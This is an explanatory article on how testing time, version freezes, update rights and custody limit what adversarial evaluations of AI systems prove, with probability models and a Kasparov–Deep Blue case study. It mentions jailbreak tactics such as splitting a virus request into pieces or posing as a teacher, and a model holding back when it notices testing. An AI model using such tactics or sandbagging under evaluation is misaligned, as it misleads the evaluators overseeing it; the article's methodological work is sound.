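# How testing time, version freezes and update rights affect what adversarial evaluations of AI prove

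## What adversarial evaluations claim and the terms that govern access

An adversarial evaluation, commonly called red-teaming in AI, is a test in which people or programs try to make a system fail. Developers, governments and outside researchers run these tests on game-playing programs, language models and the filters around those models, usually to find out whether someone hostile could make the system lose, misbehave or help with something dangerous. What a test can show depends on the testers' skill and on the agreed conditions they work under, called the *access terms*. These terms set how long the testers have, whether the system stays the same, whether its developer can repair it during testing, and who holds the copy being tested.

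In a hypothetical example, a company sells a chat assistant that should refuse to write computer viruses. It gives an outside tester an account for two weeks and asks her to get a working virus out of the assistant. She rewords the request, splits it into innocent-looking pieces, and poses as a teacher preparing a class, then writes down her verdict.

### What the tester might report

Her verdict could be any of these:

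- An *existence claim*: "this weakness exists." (Ask for the virus in ten separate pieces and the assistant writes all ten.)
- A *clean result*: "we found none in this time."
- A *safety claim*: "the released system is safe against this kind of attacker."

A claim that a weakness exists depends little on the access terms. If an attack works, and works again when a colleague tries it, the weakness is real, whether the tester had two weeks or ten minutes. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a reproducible harmful output is direct evidence that the system can produce it, while a run of harmless outputs is little evidence about whether it can produce rare harms. The tester still has to say which version she attacked, because the company may have replaced it by the time anyone reads her report, and someone has to check that a supposed virus, for example,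 really is one. One success also doesn't show how often the attack works or whether an ordinary criminal would find it.

A clean result is a true description of her two weeks. Its worth as evidence depends on how likely she was to find a weakness if there was one, which Kaur calculates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to distinguish description from inference and evaluation. Suppose 65 percent of the patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40 percent on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Saying that *other* patients would do better on the new treatment is an inference, and calling it superior is an evaluation, because side effects and cost might also matter. A safety claim based on a clean result is both an inference and an evaluation, because it extends the result from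 one tester to all attackers of some kind, from the test copy to the released system, and from "no virus" to "safe".

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write out what that stretch requires for a hypothetical developer. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting.) Their attacker is a "novice" with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. To get from the red team's results to a claim about that novice, the developer also has to defend statements like these:

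- the harmful requests in the test represent the ones a novice would make;
- the safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones in the released product;
- the red-teamers are on average more competent than novices, with competitive resources and a real incentive to win;
- the model behaves in the test as it does in deployment;
- the developer will keep the safeguards in place, and will correct the deployment within a month if the estimated risk climbs towards the limit.

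Most of these assumptions concern the terms of the test or what the developer does after it. If one of them is false, the red team's results no longer support the safety claim, even though the results themselves are unchanged.

What an evaluation proves also depends on the kind of attacker it assumes. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, advises developers to name the attackers they have in mind and state their assumptions. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, makes the attacker's strength part of the verdict. At one of its levels, the evaluator judges whether the product resists an attacker of "Moderate" potential, a rating that combines time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment. AI testing is far less settled,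 by AISI's account. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes independent tests as a snapshot and the science as too young to certify that a system is safe.

### Validity

*Validity* is the match between a claim and what the test could have revealed. One way to check it is to ask whether this test, on these terms, would have had a decent chance of showing the claim to be false if it were. The tester's two weeks are probably enough to support the claim that a bored amateur won't get a virus out of the model in an afternoon, but far too short to support the claim that a criminal gang won't manage it in a year.

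The same test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that we should validate the inferences people draw from a score rather than the test itself. Chouldechova and colleagues use a more familiar definition of validity, the extent to which an instrument measures what it purports to measure, and point out that accuracy doesn't help if the thing measured is silly. For example, a test could perfectly count replies containing the word "hibiscus", but that would be a silly definition of bad behaviour.

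What a test *could* have revealed may sound unknowable, but Kaur has a way to estimate it: run the same procedure on a reference model that definitely has the dangerous ability, and see how often the procedure brings it out. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, and almost none report the rate. (The estimate will be too generous if the real target notices that it is under test and holds back.)

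### The four access terms

The *access window* is the period in which testers can use the system. A two-week window might hold eight or eighty hours of one person's work, or eight hundred hours if the company lets in ten people. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) assume constant staffing, so that a longer window brings more expert hours. That's a fair simplification, but readers of an actual test report need to know both the window's length and the hours worked. Ten people can try ten times as many prompts in a day, but they can't so easily speed up the cycle of designing a new method, watching it fail and rebuilding it. Charnock and colleagues find that testers with three weeks or less usually have no time for that cycle. Some of the work also falls outside the window. AISI, for example, designs,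 reviews and approves its experiments before it starts to set up the model.

Neither number measures how long an attacker would need. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, puts the testing of a new chip at about three person-months. The evaluator then estimates how long the attack would take, which may differ from the time spent testing. The estimate counts working out the attack separately from repeating it with written instructions. Repeating an attack on a language model can be trivial, since anyone can paste in a prompt that took someone else a month to find.

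A *version freeze* is a commitment that the tested system will not change between stated dates. Its effect depends on what counts as the system, because a developer can change a product considerably without changing the language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The product also includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer supplies along with the user's text), filters that block requests or replies, tools such as web search, and sampling settings, which control how the model picks its words. Chouldechova and colleagues write a response as R = L(P; φ), where L is the system, P the prompt and φ the configuration, including the system prompt and sampling settings, so a freeze on the weights alone still allows φ to change.

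φ also affects the results. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures (the setting for randomness), the average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts spread out a lot. This matters because an attacker who can retry can use a prompt that works only one time in ten. Charnock and colleagues similarly point out that scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, can change performance significantly while the underlying model stays the same.

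Under Common Criteria, the evaluator checks that the tested product is configured correctly and has the same unique reference as the product up for certification. AI developers may still be changing a model in the weeks before release, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the version testers get may then differ too much from the public one. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the final one, but calls how to define that resemblance an open question. Even if the tested version is frozen perfectly, it becomes easier to break when someone publishes a new method of attack.

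An *update right* is the developer's permission to change the system during or after a test. Suppose the company blocks the tester's trick on day five. From day six she is testing a different assistant, and if she finds nothing more, that might be because the assistant improved or because she had only nine days with the new one. If the company waits until she has finished, her findings remain valid for the version she tested, but the company then releases a version she never tested. Replaying her old trick will show only that it has stopped working. To claim more, the company needs a *retest*, a fresh search for weaknesses after the change.

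A test can reasonably allow repairs partway through when rapid repair is itself one of the safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, the developer retrains its model and filters on newly discovered attacks every 24 hours. Using the same schedule in the test would distort the result, because a red-teamer with a working attack could complete all the harmful requests before the next repair, whereas a real novice could use only a few answers a day. So in the test the developer patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. This rule depends on the experts being right that a novice gains nothing from a fourth answer in a day. If they're wrong, the tested safeguards are stronger than the released ones, which favours the developer. The safety case allows a month for repairs after release, based on a simulation with example numbers in which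 risk takes three months to cross the limit once an attack has completely defeated the safeguards.

*Custody* means holding the program or the weights, and so being able to run, copy or withdraw them. Permission to query gives a tester much less control. The tester in the example can question the assistant until the company closes her account, and she has no direct way to check that the assistant she tests on Tuesday is the one she tested on Monday. Custody is also separate from how deeply testers can inspect a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can indirectly run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters.

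Developers have reasons to keep custody of their models, such as preventing theft of the weights, but this can make a test hard to repeat later. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication needs continued access to the same model after newer versions have superseded it, and only the developer can grant that access. The developer may also be able to record everything the testers type, which is why AISI raises non-logging guarantees as a way to protect its evaluations.

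### How far in the testers can see

With *black-box* access, testers send inputs and see outputs. *Gray-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, or queries to a copy of the network. *White-box* access gives testers the weights and internal states. The boundaries vary somewhat between papers. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on data of the tester's choice) as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as gray-box.

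*Checkpoints* are saved states of a model from different points in its training, so "the model" before release can mean any of several versions. *Safeguards* are measures meant to stop misuse, such as refusal training or an input filter. AISI asks to test with safeguards on and off, and for a version of the model trained only to be helpful. Otherwise, when a tester asks for a virus and doesn't get one, they can't tell whether the model is unable to write it or is refusing to.

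*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. They do if the tested version is the one the public will use. Casper and colleagues object that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures that typical test inputs don't trigger, and can't be used to study a filter separately from the rest of the system. None of this matters much for an existence claim, since one reproducible failure is enough to prove it. Deeper access is useful for a safety claim even if attackers will only ever see outputs, because it can partly make up for evaluators having less time than attackers.

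*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts this idea explicitly. Because a bad actor might put in much more effort than the red team, it gives the red team compensating advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser thresholds that make the system easier to attack. When the thresholds are looser, the tested system deliberately differs from the released one. If the red team finds no weakness, that result still applies to the released system, which should be harder to break. A weakness the red team does find may not exist in the released system, because restoring the normal thresholds might remove it.

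### Measuring a system and improving it

Red-teaming traditionally produced qualitative information about weaknesses and the attacks that expose them. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that people increasingly also use it to measure systems numerically and compare them. AISI likewise wants independent testing both to verify companies' claims and to help companies improve their safeguards. These aims are reasonable, but they call for different access terms.

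If the company mainly wants a better assistant, it should see each successful attack at once, repair the weakness and let the tester try again. It can also add the successful attacks to the training data, which Casper and colleagues list among the benefits of strong attacks. A freeze would hinder this work. If the company wants to know how strong the assistant is, it should freeze the whole system, hold back repairs (unless repair is one of the safeguards under test) and keep the tester's prompts out of training. Clymer and colleagues bar their developer from training on the red team's prompts, except for routine patching, so that the safeguards don't overfit to the red team's strategies. AISI similarly separates the tasks it uses to tune its methods from the tasks it uses for scoring. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also recommends separating the red team from the people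 who build the defences, in case they share blind spots.

The company in the example could run two weeks of attack and repair, then freeze the assistant and have it searched again for weaknesses, preferably by someone whose methods the developer hasn't already seen. If it skips the second search, it can still truthfully publish a list of the weaknesses it repaired, but it has no clean result for the version it ships.

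## How much a test that finds nothing proves

Suppose the company does run that second search, on a frozen assistant, and the testers find nothing. With simple models of testing, it's easy to calculate the chance that they would have missed a weakness, but it's harder to know when real testers and attackers fit those models. The company's numbers below are all invented.

### A fixed list of prompts

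The simplest test uses a fixed list. The company draws 300 prompts at random from the harmful requests people might send, and the assistant refuses every one. If its true failure rate on such requests is p, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1 percent this comes to a little under 5 percent, so an assistant that fails 1 percent of the time would slip at least once in about 95 out of 100 such tests. The same calculation for n prompts, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p, gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. (The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.)

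Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends it for samples above 30, but also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to tests of the assistant, because if the grader misses half the harmful replies, the bound on the true rate is 2 percent rather than 1.

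A test that finds no failures is good evidence against common failures. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of a public list called AdvBench, and compares a harm rate of 1 percent with one of 0.5 percent. If the test finds no failures, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of nearly 14, which is stronger evidence on that question than a single failure would be. When the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result multiplies the odds by only 0.77. Once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve its odds against a rate half as high.

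Calculating an upper bound on the success rate from failed attempts assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A human tester's attempts aren't independent, because she revises each prompt to make the next. If she spends 300 prompts rewording one idea, her 300 refusals count as something closer to one trial, and a bound of 1 percent is far too low. She also improves as she goes, so her next prompt may be much more likely to work than her average one was.

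Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, in which a program feeds large numbers of generated inputs to other software. Some fuzzers use what they learn from earlier inputs to choose later ones, so the chance of discovering a particular error rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this "adaptive bias" in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. Estimators designed for blind sampling then substantially understate the remaining risk, and an engineer who trusts them may stop testing when she needs a campaign orders of magnitude longer. Such estimators also understate the risk from attackers who learn from failed attempts after an AI system is released.

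### Counting tester-weeks

When testers think and revise, working time is a better measure of their effort than the number of prompts. If one tester would find a given weakness at a rate r per week, then m testers working for T weeks miss it with probability exp(−rmT). This is the earlier calculation with prompts replaced by many very short intervals of time, each with a small, independent chance of discovery.

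Suppose r = 0.25, so that one tester working alone would need four weeks on average to find the weakness, and m = 2. The chance of missing the weakness in three working days (0.6 of a week) is then exp(−0.25 × 2 × 0.6) = exp(−0.3), or 0.74. It falls to exp(−0.5) = 0.61 after one week and exp(−2) = 0.14 after four weeks (20 business days, a norm that also appears in the European and industry rules).

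Suppose the company thought beforehand that there was a 50 percent chance of such a weakness. The probability that the weakness exists and the two testers miss it in three days is 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37, and the probability that it doesn't exist is 0.5. If the testers find nothing, the chance of a weakness is therefore 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.5), or 43 percent, which is seven points lower than before the test.

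Now suppose that the testers spend their first week getting accounts to work, connecting their tools and checking their graders.

| Access window | Chance of a miss | Belief after a clean result | Chance of a miss, with a week of set-up | Belief, with a week of set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three working days | 0.74 | 43% | 1.00 | 50% |
| One week | 0.61 | 38% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Four weeks | 0.14 | 12% | 0.22 | 18% |

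The one-week test now provides no evidence, because nobody searched for weaknesses. The company could still truthfully announce that outside experts had a week with the assistant and reported no weaknesses. The two testers would need about six weeks of searching, on top of the set-up, to get the belief down to 5 percent.

The model treats testers and weeks as interchangeable, so ten people testing for one week count the same as two people testing for five. That's reasonable for a search that many people can do separately, as when OpenAI opened its Dota-playing program to the public for a few days. It's less suitable when testers have to build a new method, which is slower work. In that case r is close to zero at first and rises later, so a short test proves even less than the table suggests. Two testers who learned the same tricks from the same places also count for less than two who learned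 separately.

The model also applies to attackers, who have their own m and T. A hundred attackers, each as skilled as one tester, would put in 5,200 tester-weeks in a year, and under the model they would almost certainly find the weakness. Whoever finds it can then share it with the rest.

Another assumption of the model is that a safe assistant always passes. Kaur drops this assumption and compares how often a procedure reports a success against unsafe assistants and against safe ones. If the rates are 90 percent and 10 percent, one clean campaign, meaning one that reports no success, divides the odds that the assistant is unsafe by nine. If both rates are 90 percent, a clean campaign is no evidence of safety, despite the high success rate against unsafe assistants.

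Evaluators can measure the discovery curve instead of assuming its shape. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of illicit help from language-model agents, uses survival analysis, a method from medicine, to measure how long it takes to reach the first successful jailbreak (a prompt or series of prompts that gets past the safeguards). It counts strategies tried rather than weeks. The area under the curve distinguishes an agent that breaks early from one that breaks late, even when both end with a similar attack success rate. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the cases that survived are weak evidence that the safeguards would hold under further testing.

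### When weaknesses differ in difficulty

In practice nobody knows r, and using an average value can be badly misleading. Suppose that the weakness, if there is one, is equally likely to be easy to find (r = 0.49) or hard to find (r = 0.01). The average is still 0.25. Over four weeks, two testers miss an easy weakness with probability 0.02 and a hard one with probability 0.92, which averages to 0.47. A clean result now lowers the belief that a weakness exists from 50 percent to 32 percent, compared with 12 percent in the earlier model. Four more clean weeks lower it only to 30 percent, because the first four had already nearly ruled out an easy weakness and the testers would probably still miss a hard one.

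*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines this problem for requirements such as less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for airliner systems. It treats the failure rate as unknown. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about that rate and sees a program run for a time t0 without failure. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is then t0 / (t0 + t). If attacks continue at the same intensity, a system that has gone four weeks without a failure has a 50 percent chance of failing in the next four weeks and a 7 percent chance (4/56) of lasting another year without failing. This is more pessimistic than the earlier models, partly because the calculation excludes the possibility that the program has no faults.

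An observer can start with an opinion about the system's reliability, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one example, the developer wants a median time to failure of a million hours and will test for only a thousand. To be confident after the test that the system meets that target, the observer essentially has to believe it beforehand.

Finding and fixing faults also gives diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often tend to be found first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. From the 40th failure to the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

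Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* applies this kind of model to attackers. Each bug survives t random tests with probability exp(−Et), where E is larger for bugs that are easier to hit. The total failure rate from many bugs of different difficulty falls more slowly, as K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the testing therefore only halves the failure rate.

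His extreme case is a system with a million bugs, each of which would turn up about once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker needs only one bug, and finds one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find roughly a thousand bugs, with about a one in a thousand chance that the attacker's bug is among them. A company could therefore repair every weakness its testers reported and hardly slow the attacker down.

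Under the same formula, if testers who can see inside a system find bugs λ times as fast as outsiders, the failure rate that outsiders face drops to K/(λt). With λ = 5, four weeks of testing with inside access lower that rate as much as twenty weeks without it. The advantage disappears if attackers get the same access, for example by stealing the weights.

Anderson's model assumes random testing, but he points out that real testers pick the cases that interest them or suit their equipment. After one person has tested a program until it seems very reliable, a second person can quickly find several bugs. This is a good reason to bring a second team into an AI evaluation, and comparing the two teams' results can also help estimate how much both missed.

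### What two teams missed

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many weaknesses testers have missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For weaknesses, the first team's list serves as the marks. Suppose the first team finds 10 weaknesses in the frozen assistant and the second, working separately, finds 8, of which 4 are on the first list. The second team has found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all weaknesses, there are 20 in total (8 / 0.4). Together the teams have found 14 (10 + 8 − 4), which leaves 6 that nobody has found.

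This works only if both teams search the same set of weaknesses. Briand, El Emam and colleagues consider this condition met for software inspections because all the inspectors read the same document (*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, 1997). An AI developer needs to freeze the version being tested to meet the same condition.

Suppose instead that the company repairs the first team's 10 weaknesses before the second team starts. The second team can't rediscover any of them, so it reports only 4 of the 8 weaknesses it would otherwise have found. The overlap is now zero, and because the formula divides by the overlap, it gives no estimate. The company still has 14 findings but can't tell from them whether 6 weaknesses remain or 600. It could avoid this problem and still protect the public by repairing the live assistant and giving the second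 team a copy of the old one.

Even with a perfect freeze, the estimate of 20 is probably low, because the formula assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. Suppose 4 weaknesses are so obvious that both teams always find them, and 60 are obscure. The first team finds 6 of the obscure ones and the second finds 4 others. The lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the estimate is still 20, but there are 64 weaknesses, and neither team found 50 of them. Briand and colleagues tried several versions of the method on requirements documents from experiments at NASA, for which they knew the number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the undercount could be substantial.

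Someone also has to decide when two findings are the same weakness. If both teams got a virus by posing as teachers, but in different languages, that could count as one weakness or two. Counting only 2 matches instead of 4 doubles the estimate to 40. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, had a similar problem using capture-recapture to count actions missing from an AI agent's logs. In one environment with simulated losses, the 95 percent intervals contained the true count about 95 percent of the time when records were matched by exact identifiers, but only 40 percent of the time when they were matched by what each action did. In another simulation, a fifth more loss on the actions that one log couldn't see reduced this to 19 percent, but the intervals were barely wider and nothing in the output would have warned an auditor.

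In *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026), Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas use a single list of defect reports to estimate the chance that the next user meets a defect nobody has reported. They divide the number of defects that appear exactly once by the total number of reports. If 6 defects appear only once in 200 reports, the chance is at most about 3 percent. This upper bound holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was at or above the true figure in just 53 percent of samples. The estimate also describes ordinary users, who come across defects by chance, whereas attackers search for them.

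These methods all require the test to find something. To learn from a test that finds no real weaknesses, a company can plant some of its own beforehand, a method that Briand and colleagues trace to the software researcher Mills. If the testers find 8 of 10 planted weaknesses and no others, they presumably had an 80 percent chance of finding a similar real one, so a 50 percent belief that one exists falls to 17 percent. Briand and colleagues also report the objection that planted defects tend to be much easier to find than natural ones.

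### After a repair

After the company repairs the 14 weaknesses, the 6 that nobody found will still be there if the estimate is right, and some of the repairs may have added new ones. If each repair has a 10 percent chance of adding one, the company should expect 1.4 new weaknesses on top of the 6.

A repair can also weaken the evidence from earlier testing. Suppose that the two testers found one weakness during their four weeks, which the company then repaired, and that the chance of a second, unrelated weakness is 12 percent under the simple model. If the repair can't have added a weakness, the chance that the repaired system has one is still 12 percent. If there's a 10 percent chance that the repair added one, the figure rises to 21 percent. If there's a 30 percent chance, it rises to 38 percent, the same as after one week of testing that found nothing.

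Littlewood and Strigini think that a safety-critical project can't ignore the risk of a bad fix, since there's no limit to how much damage one can do. Most of the models they review treat fixes as perfect. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. They report that some large systems, after enough fixes, reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

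Repairs can also expose old faults. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a bug to a closed door because the code behind it can't run until someone fixes the bug, so other bugs in that code stay hidden. They argue that the hidden bugs can't affect more users than the first bug did, because only users who reached the first bug can reach the code behind it. That's reassuring about ordinary users, whose habits don't depend on the repair, but much less so about attackers, who will put their whole effort into whatever weaknesses remain.

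Enough rounds of testing and repair can in principle remove every weakness. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) proves this for a finite, fixed set of possible attacks, provided that every repair works and that testers in each round have at least some fixed chance ε of finding each remaining weakness. With N weaknesses at the start, the chance that any survive k rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^k. For 20 weaknesses, getting that bound below 5 percent takes 57 rounds if ε = 0.1 and about 600 if ε = 0.01. A system that can be attacked in only a few ways might meet these conditions, but a chat assistant almost certainly doesn't, since people can word a request in endless ways and retraining can change its response to any of them.

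In the 30 percent case, the repair raised the chance of a weakness back up to 38 percent. To bring it down to 12 percent again, the two testers would need to spend about three more weeks testing the repaired assistant without finding anything, plus any set-up time. This assumes that the new weakness is as easy to find as the old one.

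## Chess matches between champions and computers, 1997 to 2006

Between 1997 and 2006, the chess champions Garry Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik played four matches against computers. The matches work quite well as adversarial evaluations because in each one, one of the strongest players in the world spent a week or more trying to beat a program, for a lot of money and under written rules. Like the access terms of an AI test, the rules covered whether the champion got a copy of the program beforehand, what the programmers could change once the match had begun, and who could check afterwards which program had played.

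The two sides settled these questions differently for each match. In the table, a *ply* is a single move by one side, so ten ply are five moves by each side. The *opening book* is the set of stored opening moves that a program plays before it starts calculating.

| | Deep Blue, New York 1997 | Deep Fritz, Bahrain 2002 | Deep Junior, New York 2003 | Deep Fritz, Bonn 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | Kasparov | Kramnik | Kasparov | Kramnik |
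| Copy beforehand | None | Yes | Yes, up to six months old | Final version, eight weeks before |
| Changes between games | No rule against any | Opening book only, within limits | Any | Opening book within limits; bug fixes with notice |
| Check on which program played | None in the published rules | Test positions | Logs and program copy to the arbiter | Arbiter replays openings; champion may copy the engine |
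| Score, champion first | 2½–3½ | 4–4 | 3–3 | 2–4 |

### Deep Blue and the right to change it

IBM built Deep Blue, a one-off machine, to beat the world champion. Kasparov defeated the first version 4–2 in February 1996. For the rematch, its builders more than doubled the number of chess chips, to 480, and designed a new chip that recognised over 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, write that they added some of these features in response to specific problems in the 1996 games. Much of what Kasparov had learned from the first match therefore did not apply to the machine he played in the rematch.

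Rule 13 of the 1997 match let IBM replace any or all of its hardware and software "at any time during play", according to the copy of the rules posted to a computer chess forum in *A Blast from the past* (Yergin, 2005). IBM could do this work only when it wasn't Kasparov's turn to move. Work in the playing hall also had to be absolutely necessary, but work from the terminal in IBM's control room didn't.

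The clause had an innocent purpose. IBM's summary *Rules* lists a similar clause for the 1996 match, in which programming errors had crashed the machine and the team had to restart it a couple of times. But the clause allowed far more than a restart, because it didn't require IBM to restore the program that had been running or to tell anyone what it had replaced.

No rule covered changes to the computer between games. Gherrity (1997), in *DB Tweaking Between Games*, noticed this two days after the match ended and asked IBM to announce whether it had changed anything. The team's accounts provide part of the answer. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, describes one repair in his memoir *Behind Deep Blue*, quoted by other posters in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a forum thread with the chess programmer Hyatt. A bug made Deep Blue play an instantly losing rook move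 instead of the intended one on its last move of game 1, and Hsu's colleague Joe Hoane fixed it late that night. The same bug had made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training match.

The developers apparently made other changes too. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, they said they used the time between games to address weaknesses that the games had revealed. Identifying which version played each game would require a dated list of changes, which their statement does not provide.

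The hardware limited what the team could change overnight. The team could adjust in software how much weight each feature of a position got, but the chips recognised a fixed set of features, and adding another meant making new chips. Some of Deep Blue's most admired play in game 2 therefore can't have come from a change made after game 1. Deep Blue lined up its pieces behind a closed file and kept the option of opening it, which forced Kasparov to defend for most of the game. Hsu explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005) that he put this idea into the hardware after Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster on the team, demonstrated it.

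But changing the weights can also decide a game. By Hsu's account, the team sharply raised the weights for king safety shortly before the 1997 match. In game 6, Deep Blue gave up a knight for a pawn to attack Kasparov's king, and won in 19 moves. Hsu thinks the 1996 version would have lost from the same position because it would have scored the attack too low. The rules would also have allowed IBM to make this change on the morning of the game.

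Kasparov had planned to play slowly and wait for Deep Blue to make positional mistakes. He wrote afterwards that this worked perfectly in game 1 and never again. Gherrity suspected that IBM's team had repaired the weaknesses Kasparov found. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by Schaeffer and Plaat, is closer to a second explanation, that the machine may have been that strong all along and Kasparov had prepared for something much more like a commercial program. Freezing the machine for the match would have ruled out the first explanation.

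In the 1996 match, Kasparov lost the first game, then won three and drew two. Gherrity reports that the Deep Blue team said it couldn't change the program's parameters between games that year. The result fits the idea that a human who learns will overtake a machine that doesn't, but the 1996 machine was also weaker and buggier than the 1997 one, since its final chips had arrived about three weeks before the match.

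### The missing games and logs

Kasparov had not seen a single game by the new machine before the rematch. Price (1998), in *Deep Blue*, reports that Hsu defended withholding the games in a talk. Hsu said the team refused any request that would have made Kasparov a "laughingstock" if he had made it to a human rival. He argued that no challenger for the world title would hand over his recent training games, and that Kasparov could study the games of Deep Thought, an earlier machine.

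Hsu's argument is reasonable if the match was a sporting contest, but much weaker if it was a test of a machine. Price objected that IBM had used Kasparov's published games to prepare Deep Blue's openings, while Kasparov had nothing comparable to study. In the training games, Benjamin mostly played a smaller version of the machine and took moves back until he found a way to beat it, so a file of these games would have given Kasparov something close to a list of known weaknesses.

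Kasparov also wanted the machine's logs because of a move in game 2. He had expected Deep Blue to attack with its queen and win material, as he thought any computer would. It made a quiet bishop move instead, and after the next game he suggested that a human might have intervened. Two weeks after the match, he wrote in *Time* that he still hadn't received the complete printouts he had requested. IBM later published the logs online.

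The log for that move, which Hyatt reproduces, supports IBM's account. Deep Blue ranked the queen move first until it searched one level deeper, about three minutes in. Its score for the queen move then fell from 55 to 32, and it switched to the bishop move, which scored 37. Hyatt gave the position to his own program, Crafty, which made the same switch in about half a minute on newer hardware. So the move had an ordinary explanation, which an arbiter with the log could have given Kasparov the same evening.

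A log is a record kept by one of the parties, so to check it properly, someone else needs the program that produced it. With Deep Blue, even that might not have been enough. Hsu said the logs were fairly basic and couldn't record what all the chess chips were doing. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell*, his colleague Campbell says the machine wasn't entirely deterministic, so it might not have made the same move again from the same position.

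Other programs' ability to find Deep Blue's moves is good evidence that a computer could have played them, though it doesn't quite prove that Deep Blue did. Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, told the New York Times that Fritz, a commercial program, matched 80 percent of the moves within a minute or so and most of the rest after six or eight hours. Fritz never found perhaps 1 percent of them, according to the newspaper's *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997). Campbell later said that modern computers could replicate practically every move.

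### The rematch that didn't happen

Schaeffer and Plaat quote the terms on which Kasparov then challenged IBM:

- ten games over twenty days, in the autumn of 1997;
- the logs, in advance, of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral player or another computer, with his representative present;
- an independent organiser in place of IBM;
- all the prize money to the winner.

Kasparov didn't ask for a copy of Deep Blue or a ban on changing it between games. A copy would have been hard to provide, because the machine was a 30-processor computer with 480 custom chips. The ten supervised games would have shown him how it played at the time, but each later change would have made them less informative. The independent organiser he wanted would have addressed a conflict of interest, because IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor paying the officials. Schaeffer and Plaat don't doubt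 the officials' integrity, but they think he had a point.

IBM declined a rematch and retired Deep Blue, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* records. Part of the machine went to the Smithsonian, and one of its two towers is on display at the Computer History Museum in California. Because only IBM had custody of Deep Blue, nobody else could test it again after IBM lost interest.

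After leaving IBM, Hsu spent what he called a small personal fortune on the rights to the chess chip, hoping to give Kasparov a rematch. According to Hsu's open letter, summarised in *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000), Kasparov's agent eventually replied that "Gary does not want to be involved in any way." This is only Hsu's side of the story. Any machine he built around the chip would have been a new one, so a match against it would have revealed little about what happened in 1997.

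Deep Blue's win over Kasparov shows that a machine, with a team free to adjust it, could beat the world champion over six games. Both sides describe the match in roughly those terms. *Man vs Machine*, on Kasparov's website, describes the format as machine and humans against a human, and Hsu told the Computer History Museum that both sides always had people behind them. Showing that Deep Blue was the stronger player would take more evidence. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, and that Deep Blue had yet to show it could beat other top grandmasters.

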